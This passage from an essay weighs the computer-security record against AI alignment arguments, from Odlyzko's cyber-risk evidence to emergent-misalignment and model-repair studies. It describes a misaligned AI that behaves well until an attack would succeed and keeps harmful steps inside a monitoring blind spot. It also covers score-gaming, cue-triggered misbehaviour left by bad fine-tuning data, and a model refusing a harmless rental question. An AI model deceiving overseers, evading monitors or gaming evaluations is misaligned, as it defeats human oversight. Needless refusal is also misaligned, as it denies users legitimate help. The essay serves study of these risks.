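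Maersk recovered well but had planned poorly. Like the programmer in Yudkowsky's dialogue who hides keys in many places, it had many copies, but one attack could reach all of them. Odlyzko recommends backups that are hard to corrupt, which most companies could make now, and suggests that engineers could formally verify the small systems that run them.

**Differences between systems make them harder to attack.** NotPetya infected only Windows machines, and CrowdStrike's update crashed fewer than one in a hundred of those. Odlyzko goes further and advises engineers to "build dirty", because tangled systems with many logs and cross-checks make it harder for an intruder to explore without leaving traces or breaking something. Intruders also make mistakes, and large crimes need more people, such as money launderers, who may make mistakes too. Odlyzko's advice contrasts with the small, clean design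 of seL4, but both can be right if the critical core is simple and the rest of the organisation is varied.

**Physical and legal checks limit the harm from insecure software.** Businesses relied on faxed signatures for decades, even though anyone could forge one. According to Odlyzko, a forged fax could seldom do much harm alone, because the deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Voting machines are insecure too, but officials can recount paper ballots. These checks work partly by slowing things down, which gives people time to notice problems.

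### Is security "not very important"?

Odlyzko's 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* draws these ideas together. In the extracts in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019), he argues that experts promised truly secure systems if they were given enough money and authority, but nobody knows how to build a secure system of any real complexity. He says they also warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" if nobody listened, and it hasn't come, even though most organisations didn't bother with simple protections that had been available for decades.

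Odlyzko is less complacent than the title of his essay suggests. He thinks one or more digital Pearl Harbors will almost surely happen. He argues that societies also suffer hurricanes and financial crashes, and should compare all these dangers when deciding how much to spend on each.

In *Cybersecurity is not very important*, a short response named after the essay, Adam Shostack agreed with more of the essay than he disagreed with. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted that things had gone tolerably so far but worried that security would become "a matter of life and death" as computers gained autonomy and control over physical objects. Schneier's readers were harsher. One said the essay showed people getting used to a danger because nothing had gone wrong yet. Another complained that it ignored who bears the harm, since a company that sells insecure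 gadgets leaves most of it to strangers.

Odlyzko's evidence is good on everyday losses but weak on rare disasters. If the chance of a digital catastrophe were a constant 2% a year, thirty years would pass without one about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Even at 10% a year, this would happen about 4% of the time. The calm since the internet became commercial in the 1990s therefore rules out a very high risk, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is 2% a year or close to zero. Over a century, a 2% annual risk would be more likely than not to produce a catastrophe.

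### Strong defences or restrained attackers?

A commenter on Schneier's post proposed instead that foreign governments might already have access to industrial systems and be saving it until they need it. Another replied that such attacks had been rare even between countries at war, which suggested they weren't easy.

Later evidence supports the first commenter on the question of access. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had got into the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. If that is right, the absence of damage was very weak evidence that the defences were good. The hackers still may not have been able to cause a catastrophe, because getting into a network is easier than keeping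 a country's power off for months.

Insurers have to price attacks that haven't happened. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge imagined malicious software that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without electricity. They estimated the loss at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack disrupting a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

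These scenarios are hypothetical, and they include features that real events have mostly lacked: huge numbers of people depend on one system, the attackers want to do damage, and the victims can't simply restore a backup. Even so, $3.5 trillion is well under 1% of what the world produces in five years. Insurers seem to take such attacks seriously, though. Several refused to cover Merck's losses from NotPetya, arguing that the attack was an act of war. After the courts sided with Merck, Lloyd's told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Insurers are willing to cover attacks by criminals, who are numerous and fairly predictable, but they are much less willing to rely on governments' continued restraint.

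### Would these protections work against a capable AI system?

Suppose the harmful actor were an AI system that was better than most human experts at breaking into computers and was pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

The need for profit would be the weakest protection against such a system, which might not pursue money, or might pursue it only as a means to something else. AI could also make more attacks profitable for human criminals. If software could find out each dog's name for one cent instead of a dollar, the attack that lost $500,000 would make $490,000. Many people are safe today only because an hour spent attacking them would cost a criminal more than it earned.

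Deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. A model's operators can switch it off or retrain it, though nobody can imprison it or retaliate against its country. A model that understood this might behave well until it expected an attack to succeed, and until then it would look the same from the outside as a well-aligned one. Volt Typhoon poses a similar problem, except that intelligence agencies know roughly what a rival government wants.

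Backups are more robust, because no attacker, however intelligent, can reach a disconnected copy of the data. But they only restore data. They can't bring back people who died because a hospital's equipment failed, or retrieve a model that has copied itself to computers its developers don't control. They also work only if somebody notices the problem while a clean copy still exists.

Variety could become less useful. A tangled network slows a human intruder who has a few weeks to understand it, but AI systems can read code far faster. They have already found flaws that reviewers missed for decades. Organisations may also become more alike if many of them give the same model access to their systems. A fault in that model would then reach all of them, as CrowdStrike's did. Competition between developers would help if their models don't all fail in the same way.

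The physical and legal checks may last longest, but only if people keep them independent. A forged fax was fairly harmless because a different person answered the phone. If one AI system drafts the contract, answers the call and approves the payment, the company's three checks effectively become one. Delays are also expensive, so companies are constantly tempted to automate them away.

Attackers' mistakes also provide some protection, since the AI models that the UK AI Security Institute tested still failed many of their simulated attacks. It would be unwise to rely on such mistakes for long.

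### The optimist's inference and the pessimist's reply

For decades, experts said that only thoroughly secure software would be good enough. People used insecure software anyway, and police, backups, paper and luck together protected them well enough. An optimist could conclude that we may survive imperfectly aligned AI in the same way.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a version of this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on the blog Windows on Theory in January 2025. He expects AI safety, like computer security, to come from many layers of defence instead of one brilliant idea, and he thinks humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, a badly "misaligned" person whose country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Barak also argues that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker needs only one success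 to get a dangerous answer out of a model but has to avoid detection every time.

This reverses the asymmetry that favours attackers in ordinary security. If a harmful plan takes 200 steps and each has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the plan goes unnoticed only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent. An AI system that found a blind spot in the monitoring could keep all 200 steps inside it, and the chance of detection would then be zero.

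The pessimist replies that recovery has always depended on a limited opponent and a second chance. Nothing in the NotPetya attack stopped Maersk's engineers from flying the surviving copy out of Ghana. A capable adversary would have looked for every backup first, as ransomware gangs already do, and would have kept interfering with the repairs. Barak's comparison with aviation also supports the pessimist. Aviation took about 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly a factor of a hundred, and he says that AI developers don't have 50 years. Investigators also survived to study each crash, which might not be true after an AI catastrophe.

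Kim Jong Un is a weak example for the optimist, because far more powerful countries can deter him. The comparison works for AI only if no misaligned system ever becomes much stronger than everything that could oppose it. Odlyzko's evidence can't show whether that will be true, since every attacker in it was a person or group of people with rivals of roughly equal ability.

The record does support the optimist about the period before that point. While people can still notice a failure, shut the system down and restore what it damaged, they don't need perfect alignment any more than banks needed perfect software. Because this depends on being able to recover, it is also a reason to protect the means of recovery early. Maersk's last copy survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and the operators of an AI system would have to disconnect theirs on purpose.

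## The objection that an aligned system has no adversary inside it

A person who wanted to get in was behind nearly every break-in in the security record. Premise 5 of the alignment argument requires something in an AI system to play that person's role. In March 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, replying to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, argued that AI systems usually contain no such adversary.

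### Pope's objection

Pope thinks the security mindset depends on the unstated premise that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard alignment is and which research is worth doing. He sees little reason to believe this, because most fields are not like security. He argues that people find the mindset so counterintuitive because most work doesn't call for it. Raising children is our one example of giving an intelligent being good values, and Pope thinks a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible.

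Pope's main argument is that the laws governing training don't adapt to a method the way attackers adapt to a defense. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and change their methods, and before long it blocks almost none. But if a training method produces an AI system with human-compatible values 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less effective the next time. He considers such a method very close to a full solution.

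This fairly describes the filters that elspood's developers kept adding against cross-site scripting, but not Rust. Attackers know exactly how Rust works, and memory flaws in Android's Rust code are still rare. So defenders in security can sometimes make permanent gains too. A 99% success rate is also less reassuring if developers use the method often. Over 100 independent training runs, the chance that it works every time is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Those odds are tolerable if developers can recognise a failed model and delete it, but not if premise 7 is true and they may be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

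Pope accepts that users attack models with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, but he argues that the model isn't trying to jailbreak itself. He also denies that good values have to withstand every possible input. Enough pain or starvation would make anyone act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone is misaligned. He thinks the important question is whether a system steers towards or away from situations that would corrupt its values, and he quotes answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that favour steering away. Those answers are weak evidence, since developers train models to give answers that people approve of, whether or not the models would act accordingly.

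### What Pope and his critics agree on

Pope concedes that a misaligned AI would be a thinking adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He adds that this possible future AI can't reach back in time to sabotage the research meant to prevent it.

One commenter asked how Pope accounted for AI systems that game their specifications, scoring well without doing what their developers intended. Pope answered that building systems that don't do this is the real alignment problem, and that researchers have made enormous progress on it. He cited a language model that relied less on superficial shortcuts in a small set of examples, and more on general rules of language, after more pre-training.

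The commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but disagreed with the conclusion. Training searches for a program that scores well on a chosen measure and a chosen set of examples. The search is neutral, but the choice of measure and examples determines whether the resulting program is an adversary. The commenter thought most choices would produce a misaligned system, so developers need the security mindset when they choose, before any adversary exists.

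The commenter, who lived with three small children, also questioned the parenting example. Adults childproof a house by looking for everything a curious child might get into, even though the child means no harm. This is a good example of defending against a search when there is no enemy, but the commenter acknowledged that it concerns the child's safety more than the child's values.

An earlier debate in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* had reached much the same point. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that developers need very low failure rates, but "in the absence of adversarial optimization". A random failure could create an adversary, so it's important to prevent such failures, but until then nothing is looking for a way past the safeguards. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid ever creating a powerful adversary, and thinks this is most of the difficulty.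 Shah answered that they all had the same aim. They disagreed about how much room for error developers have.

### A system that fools its own evaluator

Some designs put something like an attacker inside the system. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2022) describes them. Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, a plan that fools the grader serves that aim as well as one that makes diamonds, and may score far higher.

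Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. They behave alike while they are young. Then the second child realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they involve him. If the child is intelligent enough, he finds a bizarre plan that makes her give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for such a plan.

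Turner thinks the same thing would happen with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, if the actor is clever enough and searches widely enough. He concludes that the design causes the problem and that developers should avoid that design. He accepts much of what MIRI says about search but rejects the idea that every aligned system must withstand such a search.

### Picking the best of a million plans

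A small example shows how searching can do an attacker's work. Suppose a planner scores plans from 0 to 100, and the scores are accurate except for one plan in 100,000. That plan is harmful, but an error adds 1,000 points to its score. The planner generates N plans independently and carries out the one with the highest score, so it will choose a harmful plan whenever there is one among the N. The chance of this is

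1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

| Plans considered (N) | Expected errors among them | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The scoring is equally accurate in every row, and no part of the planner wants to do harm. About 69,000 plans are enough for an even chance of disaster. Scott Garrabrant makes the same point in *Optimization Amplifies* with numbers drawn from a bell curve. A single draw is very unlikely to be more than four standard deviations above the average, but the largest of many draws almost certainly will be. (He puts the chance for one draw at about 0.006%, which also counts draws equally far below the average. The correct figure is about 0.003%.)

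A system doesn't have to search this way. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans and puts most of his effort into thinking of sensible ones. With three plans, the chance of an error is 0.003%. A system could also consider many plans while avoiding the kinds it knows it judges badly. If that reduced the error rate to one in a billion, the chance of an error across a million plans would be 0.1%. Turner expects an AI system that really valued diamonds, and could reflect on its own thinking, to avoid those plans on its own, because it would end up with fewer diamonds if it fooled itself.

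The danger depends on the errors being large. If no score were wrong by more than 5 points, the chosen plan could be at most 10 points worse than the best one available, however many plans the system considered. Searching more would then usually help.

The risk from small searches also adds up. If the three-plan system makes 333,333 decisions, it too considers about a million plans. About ten of them will be harmful, and it will choose nearly all of those. That is an excellent record if people can undo ten bad decisions, but not if any one of them could be fatal. The wide search is still worse per decision, because it fails almost every time.

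A commenter on Turner's essay made a similar point about human societies, which regularly produce cults and destructive ideologies even though nobody considers every possible idea. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking, and could come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner replied that in most such cases other people were deliberately spreading the idea. The commenter thought that many had started with someone sincerely trying to answer a hard question, and Turner said this raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

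Others asked whether developers could realistically avoid the design. If searching for high-scoring plans works well, a company that gives it up may lose to one that doesn't. Turner replied that he wasn't against planning, and that searching every possible plan is wasteful because the system has to defend its evaluator against its own search. His argument is convincing for exhaustive search, but the planner in the example goes wrong long before it has considered every plan.

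Developers would still have to produce a system like the child who cares about working hard. Turner suggests starting with a pre-trained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds, and he admits that a system with bad values would still kill people. His argument is about how a finished system makes decisions, but training is a search for weights that score well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the score that the main system is trained on. The risk is lower if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper only inspects the main system for hidden goals. Developers should therefore keep some of their checks out of training.

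### Does a stronger learner make training adversarial?

In MIRI's dialogue, Coral argues that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. A system with no failure modes is safe from an enemy of any intelligence, but if it does have some, it is much harder to keep out of them when something is selecting for them than when they come up only by accident. The best-of-N planner selects for failure modes without an enemy, so having no enemy isn't enough to make a system safe.

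The 2024 post *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to extend the point to training in general. Developers rely on assumptions about what a system will learn. If an assumption is false, a learner more capable than the developers may discover this or learn something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner, which puts them in conflict with their own system even though it isn't hostile to them.

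One of the post's examples is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations became more cannibalistic and ate their eggs and larvae. Others developed more slowly or had fewer offspring, which are much milder ways to achieve the same result. Nothing was trying to thwart Wade, who got exactly what he selected for. Selection favored any available trait that kept the number of adults low, good or bad, whereas an enemy would have sought out the nastiest one.

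Another example is an AI programmer that developers reward for good code and penalise for security flaws. If the reviewers miss a flaw, the program gets full marks, and the post concludes that training will reinforce writing flaws that reviewers can't see. This overstates the effect, because a program without the flaw would have got the same marks. Training fails to discourage invisible flaws, but it favours them only if they raise the code's score in another way, such as by making it faster. That can easily happen, but it has to be shown case by case.

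A commenter objected to the post's emphasis on discovery, arguing that a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The post's author replied that the important assumptions are about the learner itself, such as the assumption that a system trained to predict text won't learn to plan for distant goals. This answers the reactor example better than the example of the intelligent system. Whether a capable model would exploit a false assumption it noticed depends on what the model is trying to do, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

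### Choosing the opponent

*Extreme Security*, a post on LessWrong, argues that critics of alignment proposals don't state a threat model, and instead respond to each proposed safeguard by imagining an AI system with exactly the abilities and intentions needed to defeat it. The post compares this to defending against a supervillain who designed the system to pass every check, when developers can choose what kind of system they face by choosing how to train it. It accepts that arguments about which minds training will produce are fragile. But it argues that anyone who claims a safeguard *will* fail, and not merely that it's very risky, needs to give evidence that training would produce a mind that defeats it.

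A commenter answered that nobody has to design the system to pass the checks, because checking selects for models that pass. Some numbers show when this matters. Suppose developers could draw ten million models at random, and their checks passed every aligned model and mistakenly passed one misaligned model in 10,000:

| Share of models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
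|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

The checks are identical, and the result depends almost entirely on how rare aligned models were to begin with. The commenter believes they are extremely rare. Pope would reply that training doesn't draw models at random, and that starting from human text makes human-like values far more likely. Nobody has measured what share of systems much more capable than people would be aligned.

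### If an attacker can't cause a failure, can chance?

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave another reason to think about attackers, besides the threat from real ones. He argued that attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case, because if someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't start deceiving them by accident.

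That inference depends on how good the attacker is. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that catastrophic inputs can be so rare that a red team can't find any, even though its method has a small chance of producing one. Suppose one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, and each input the red team tries is a thousand times more likely to cause one than a random input. Each attempt then has a one in a million chance of succeeding, so after a million attempts there is a 37% chance that the team has found nothing. If people then use the model ten billion times, they should expect about ten catastrophes.

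Ordinary use hits the failure by chance here because it involves so many more attempts. The red team's million attempts are as effective as a billion random ones, but the model's ordinary use amounts to ten billion. For Carlini's inference to hold, the team's skill and effort together have to outweigh everything the model will do after release. The Firefox searches give a reason not to assume that they do, since each new AI model found flaws that earlier ones had missed. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that estimate how likely a red team's process is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never produced one.

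The inference can also fail if the testers can't recreate the situation that matters. A red team can tell a model that nobody is watching, but a model that recognises tests may still behave as if it is being watched.

Even if surviving every capable attacker shows that ordinary use is safe, a successful attack doesn't show that ordinary use is dangerous. Pope makes the same point with the example of torture. Worst-case safety is necessary only if something in ordinary use searches as hard as an attacker would, such as the model's own planner, another AI system or millions of users.

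Carlini seems to agree that researchers should avoid requiring worst-case safety if they can. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't include solving adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a learned model get them wrong. He told them "you're going to lose" if solving alignment also requires solving those.

### What each side expects of today's models

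Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, named the two positions in an October 2025 talk written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so a single weak point can be fatal. In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but a system that starts close enough to good behaviour gets pulled the rest of the way, and several imperfect methods can work together. Irving said nobody knows which world we are in, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and use their systems.

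The two positions lead to different expectations about models that already exist:

| | If Pope is right | If MIRI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with no attacker | Serious misbehaviour is rare and becomes rarer as models improve | Models exploit gaps in how developers score them, and better models find more gaps |
| Jailbreaks | They work, but reveal little about what the model does unprompted | They reveal failures that a strong search inside the system could also reach |
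| A bad habit that developers have trained away | It mostly stays away | It comes back in a form that the checks miss |
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | Good behaviour usually carries over | Good behaviour often stops where the training did |

Irving's experience supports the pessimistic answer in the last row. In August 2026 he told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a language model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. They then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was weak by current standards, and the interviewer suggested that a more capable model would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving thought that better models probably do generalise better, but not reliably enough to depend on. He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable an everyday question about his rental contract,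 and it had refused to answer because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

The companies building these models are generally more hopeful. Irving recalled disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere beyond human ability, where developers have no data and people can no longer judge what the model is doing.

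If there is such a change, good behaviour today is only modest evidence for Basinland. Bad behaviour today is limited evidence too. Models already game the scores that developers give them, and Irving sees no strong argument that a model that does this would become good once it was capable of something worse. But Yudkowsky has long held that the most dangerous problems don't show up in the same form in present systems. He can therefore accept good results from today's models without giving up his view, but bad results also support it less than they would if he had clearly predicted them.

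## How learned models differ from written programs

Premise 6 of the alignment argument assumes that bad behaviours in a trained model are about as plentiful, and as easy to find, as flaws in code. This could be wrong in either direction, because developers make models and programs so differently.

### Tolerance of damage

Critics of the security analogy often point out that programs are brittle. Changing one byte of a program's instructions can make it crash or do something else entirely. A neural network usually keeps working after someone adds a little random noise to its weights or deletes some of them, and developers can train the same design at many sizes. The critics argue that if software is insecure because it is brittle, its security record is a poor guide to neural networks, which are not brittle.

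Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in seven ways, including adding random noise, deleting whole layers, and pruning, which developers use to make models cheaper to run by setting some of the weights to zero. Few programs would still work with half their instructions deleted, but when Wang and Bagci zeroed half the weights in the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, its perplexity rose by only 30%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would be as hard to predict.

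But it matters a great deal which half is removed. The 30% figure comes from a method that accounts for how strong a signal each weight receives. A cruder method that removes the smallest weights raised perplexity more than a hundredfold. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few specially chosen weights in another seven-billion-weight model, and its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Four other models collapsed similarly. In five more, where they chose weights by size alone, zeroing them had no measurable effect, so it is unclear whether every model has such weak points.

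Tolerance of random damage is also weak evidence that a model can withstand inputs that someone has chosen. Suppose a simple model adds up 10,000 numbers, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and approves a request if the total is above zero. A bad request scores −10. If every number shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000), so the model still rejects the request. An attacker who knows the signs can make every shift raise the total, which adds 100 (0.01 × 10,000) and brings it to 90, so the model approves the request. Real models are more complicated, but attackers have repeatedly beaten defences against chosen inputs.

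Changes to a prompt can lower a model's scores even if nobody designed them to break that model. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that padding a prompt with extra text lowered scores by up to 27%, and that word-level changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt openly available models.

Damage to a learned model can also be harder to notice than a bug in a written program. Crashes often reveal buffer overflows, but the models that Wang and Bagci damaged kept giving fluent answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. The models lost facts with rare answers first, so an average score could hide the loss. Wang and Bagci didn't test honesty or restraint, but if a refusal that a model seldom needs behaves like a fact that people seldom mention, it could disappear without anyone noticing.

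A small mistake in training will usually leave a model slightly worse instead of wrecking it. This tolerance is a reason to be a little more hopeful about accidents, but not about cases where an attacker or the model's own planner searches for errors to exploit.

### No complete statement of what a model should do

A machine can check a program against a rule such as "never write outside the eight-byte buffer". Nobody has a complete statement of what a general-purpose model should do, and the lack of one is also the main gap in the proposals for proved AI. Developers rely on substitutes, such as example answers, people's ratings and benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule). A model can do well on all of these without doing what its developers meant. Taken alone, this difference makes alignment harder than software security.

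A model trained on a huge amount of human text may already have learned much of what a specification would have to include, because people often write about what they want and what they consider cheating. A user who asks such a model to tidy up some files shouldn't have to tell it not to delete the only copy of a thesis, whereas a programmer would have to write that rule into an ordinary program.

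Learned models may also need less precision than written programs. An encryption program has one correct output for each message and key, but a letter can be summarised well in thousands of ways. A model can therefore be imprecise in most of what it does and still be aligned, provided it avoids the few actions that would be disastrous.

A model can know what people want without acting on it. One that can explain why tampering with tests is cheating may still do it if training rewarded tampering. Learning from human text reduces how much developers have to write down, but they still have to train the model to act on what it knows. Nobody has measured how far that learning makes up for the missing specification.

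### Repair by retraining

Replacing `gets` with `fgets` in a C program changes one line, which a reviewer can see. Software updates can still cause failures, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, but engineers can compare the program before and after. Retraining a model to fix one behavior changes weights that the model also uses for other behaviors.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further, on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). It was as if a bad patch to a program's calendar had made the program start stealing from the payroll. The researchers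 called this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect. On the standard questions, training on the same insecure code didn't either when the users had asked for the code to use in teaching. So the apparent reason for the code seems to matter as well as the code itself. This is some evidence that models pick up intentions, including bad ones, from text.

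*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reproducing the result with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using 6,000 coding requests. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. Subtle errors are also the most likely to get past whoever checks the training data.

Stopping training early can often prevent this damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned on average 93% of the intended task before the misalignment appeared, and that stopping early would have completely avoided 71% of cases while keeping at least 90% of the performance. But developers can stop at the right moment only if they are already testing for misalignment.

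Dubiński and colleagues examined whether developers could prevent or repair the damage with good data. They asked each model ordinary questions, then similar questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of code:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% for one question about a fishing trip |
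| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data hid the problem without removing it, much as elspood's developers kept blocking the last attack without fixing the cause. Training on good conversations afterwards worked far better, but about one answer in 240 was still misaligned when the cue was present, compared with none from a model that had never seen the insecure code. The researchers had put the bad behaviour there on purpose and knew which cue to try, whereas a developer who had let in some bad data by accident would not know that the behaviour was there or which cue triggered it.

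Retraining can also spread good behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on fixing ten known failures, one at a time, in models with two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, complying with jailbreaks and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents read earlier research, devised a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

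A method's score was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed, so going from 40 to 70 out of 100 would count as 50%. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing models on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a score. This filter could miss a fall of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if the training had no effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because some cases used the same original model.

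The repairs also generalized little beyond the tests used to develop them. One team of agents used a single benchmark to work on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

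Chen and colleagues didn't check in the main experiments whether repairing one failure worsened another, but they did in two further runs on larger models, where agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour together. In the run on a 32-billion-weight model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten, and only two made any of them significantly worse. The usual side effect was that the model refused harmless requests more often, which happened in 69 of the 73 attempts that the researchers rejected. The highest-scoring of these 69 scored more than twice as well as the best attempt they accepted. The researchers didn't measure failures outside the ten, or test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

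A patch usually removes one flaw, whereas retraining can improve many behaviours at once. In another of the team's experiments, training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap across ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. The released version closed 72%. This makes the forecast more hopeful than with software for failures that developers know about and can measure. It is less hopeful for other failures, because developers can't list everything else that retraining has changed.

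### What people can learn from looking inside

Anyone who knows C can find a call to the unsafe function `gets`. Reading code doesn't catch every flaw, and one in OpenBSD survived for 27 years in public code that experts had reviewed. But once someone finds the faulty line, others can see why it is wrong and check the correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no line that a reviewer could read as a rule. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do.

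By 2026 researchers could link some kinds of behaviour to patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a finding that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data develop a shared internal pattern for general misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before narrow training to predict alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. Researchers can also use such patterns to change a model's behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), about three quarters of the agents' methods changed activations directly, typically to push the model away from sycophancy while it produced better examples for its own training.

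This is more like a blood test than like reading source code. A known marker can suggest that a known problem is present, but a negative result doesn't rule out a different problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice make harmful recommendations, so one marker might not cover both. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Dubiński and colleagues found their hidden cases by changing the questions, and none of these results would let a developer conclude from a model's weights that no cue will ever set off bad behaviour.

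Learned models are harder to inspect than written programs, and for now this makes alignment harder than software security. This disadvantage may shrink the fastest, because developers can record every activation, replay the same conversation as often as they like and change one part of the network at a time.

### Second chances

AI developers, like software makers, can still repair a product after release, although they can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

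Pessimists doubt that this will last for very capable systems, which is premise 7 of the alignment argument. They think developers can recover from failures today because the models are weak. Optimists reply that developers can test models in simulations first, because developers control what a model sees. For example, they could place a model in a simulated company with a fake security hole and watch whether it breaks in. A failure there would do no damage, and developers could correct it before release.

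A rehearsal is useful only if the model would behave the same way in the real situation. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes would probably have passed any rehearsal that didn't involve fish or the sea, even though no deception was involved. Rehearsals are even less reliable for models that recognise tests.

Developers might also use each generation of models to repair a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by using the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to repair the early version of Opus 4.8. The two models were very close in general capability, scoring 158 and 156 on one index. The researchers warn that harder failures may appear only during tasks lasting days, which would make each repair much slower to test. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, and developers would get fewer chances to correct each generation before the next.

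## Experiments in which people attack learned models

People have been attacking learned models for more than ten years, first to make them misread pictures and more recently to make them give dangerous answers. These experiments are the closest parallel to the security record because they involve a real adversary. They also provide some measurements relevant to premise 6 of the alignment argument, that bad behaviours in a model are about as plentiful and easy to find as flaws in code.

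### A cat that became guacamole

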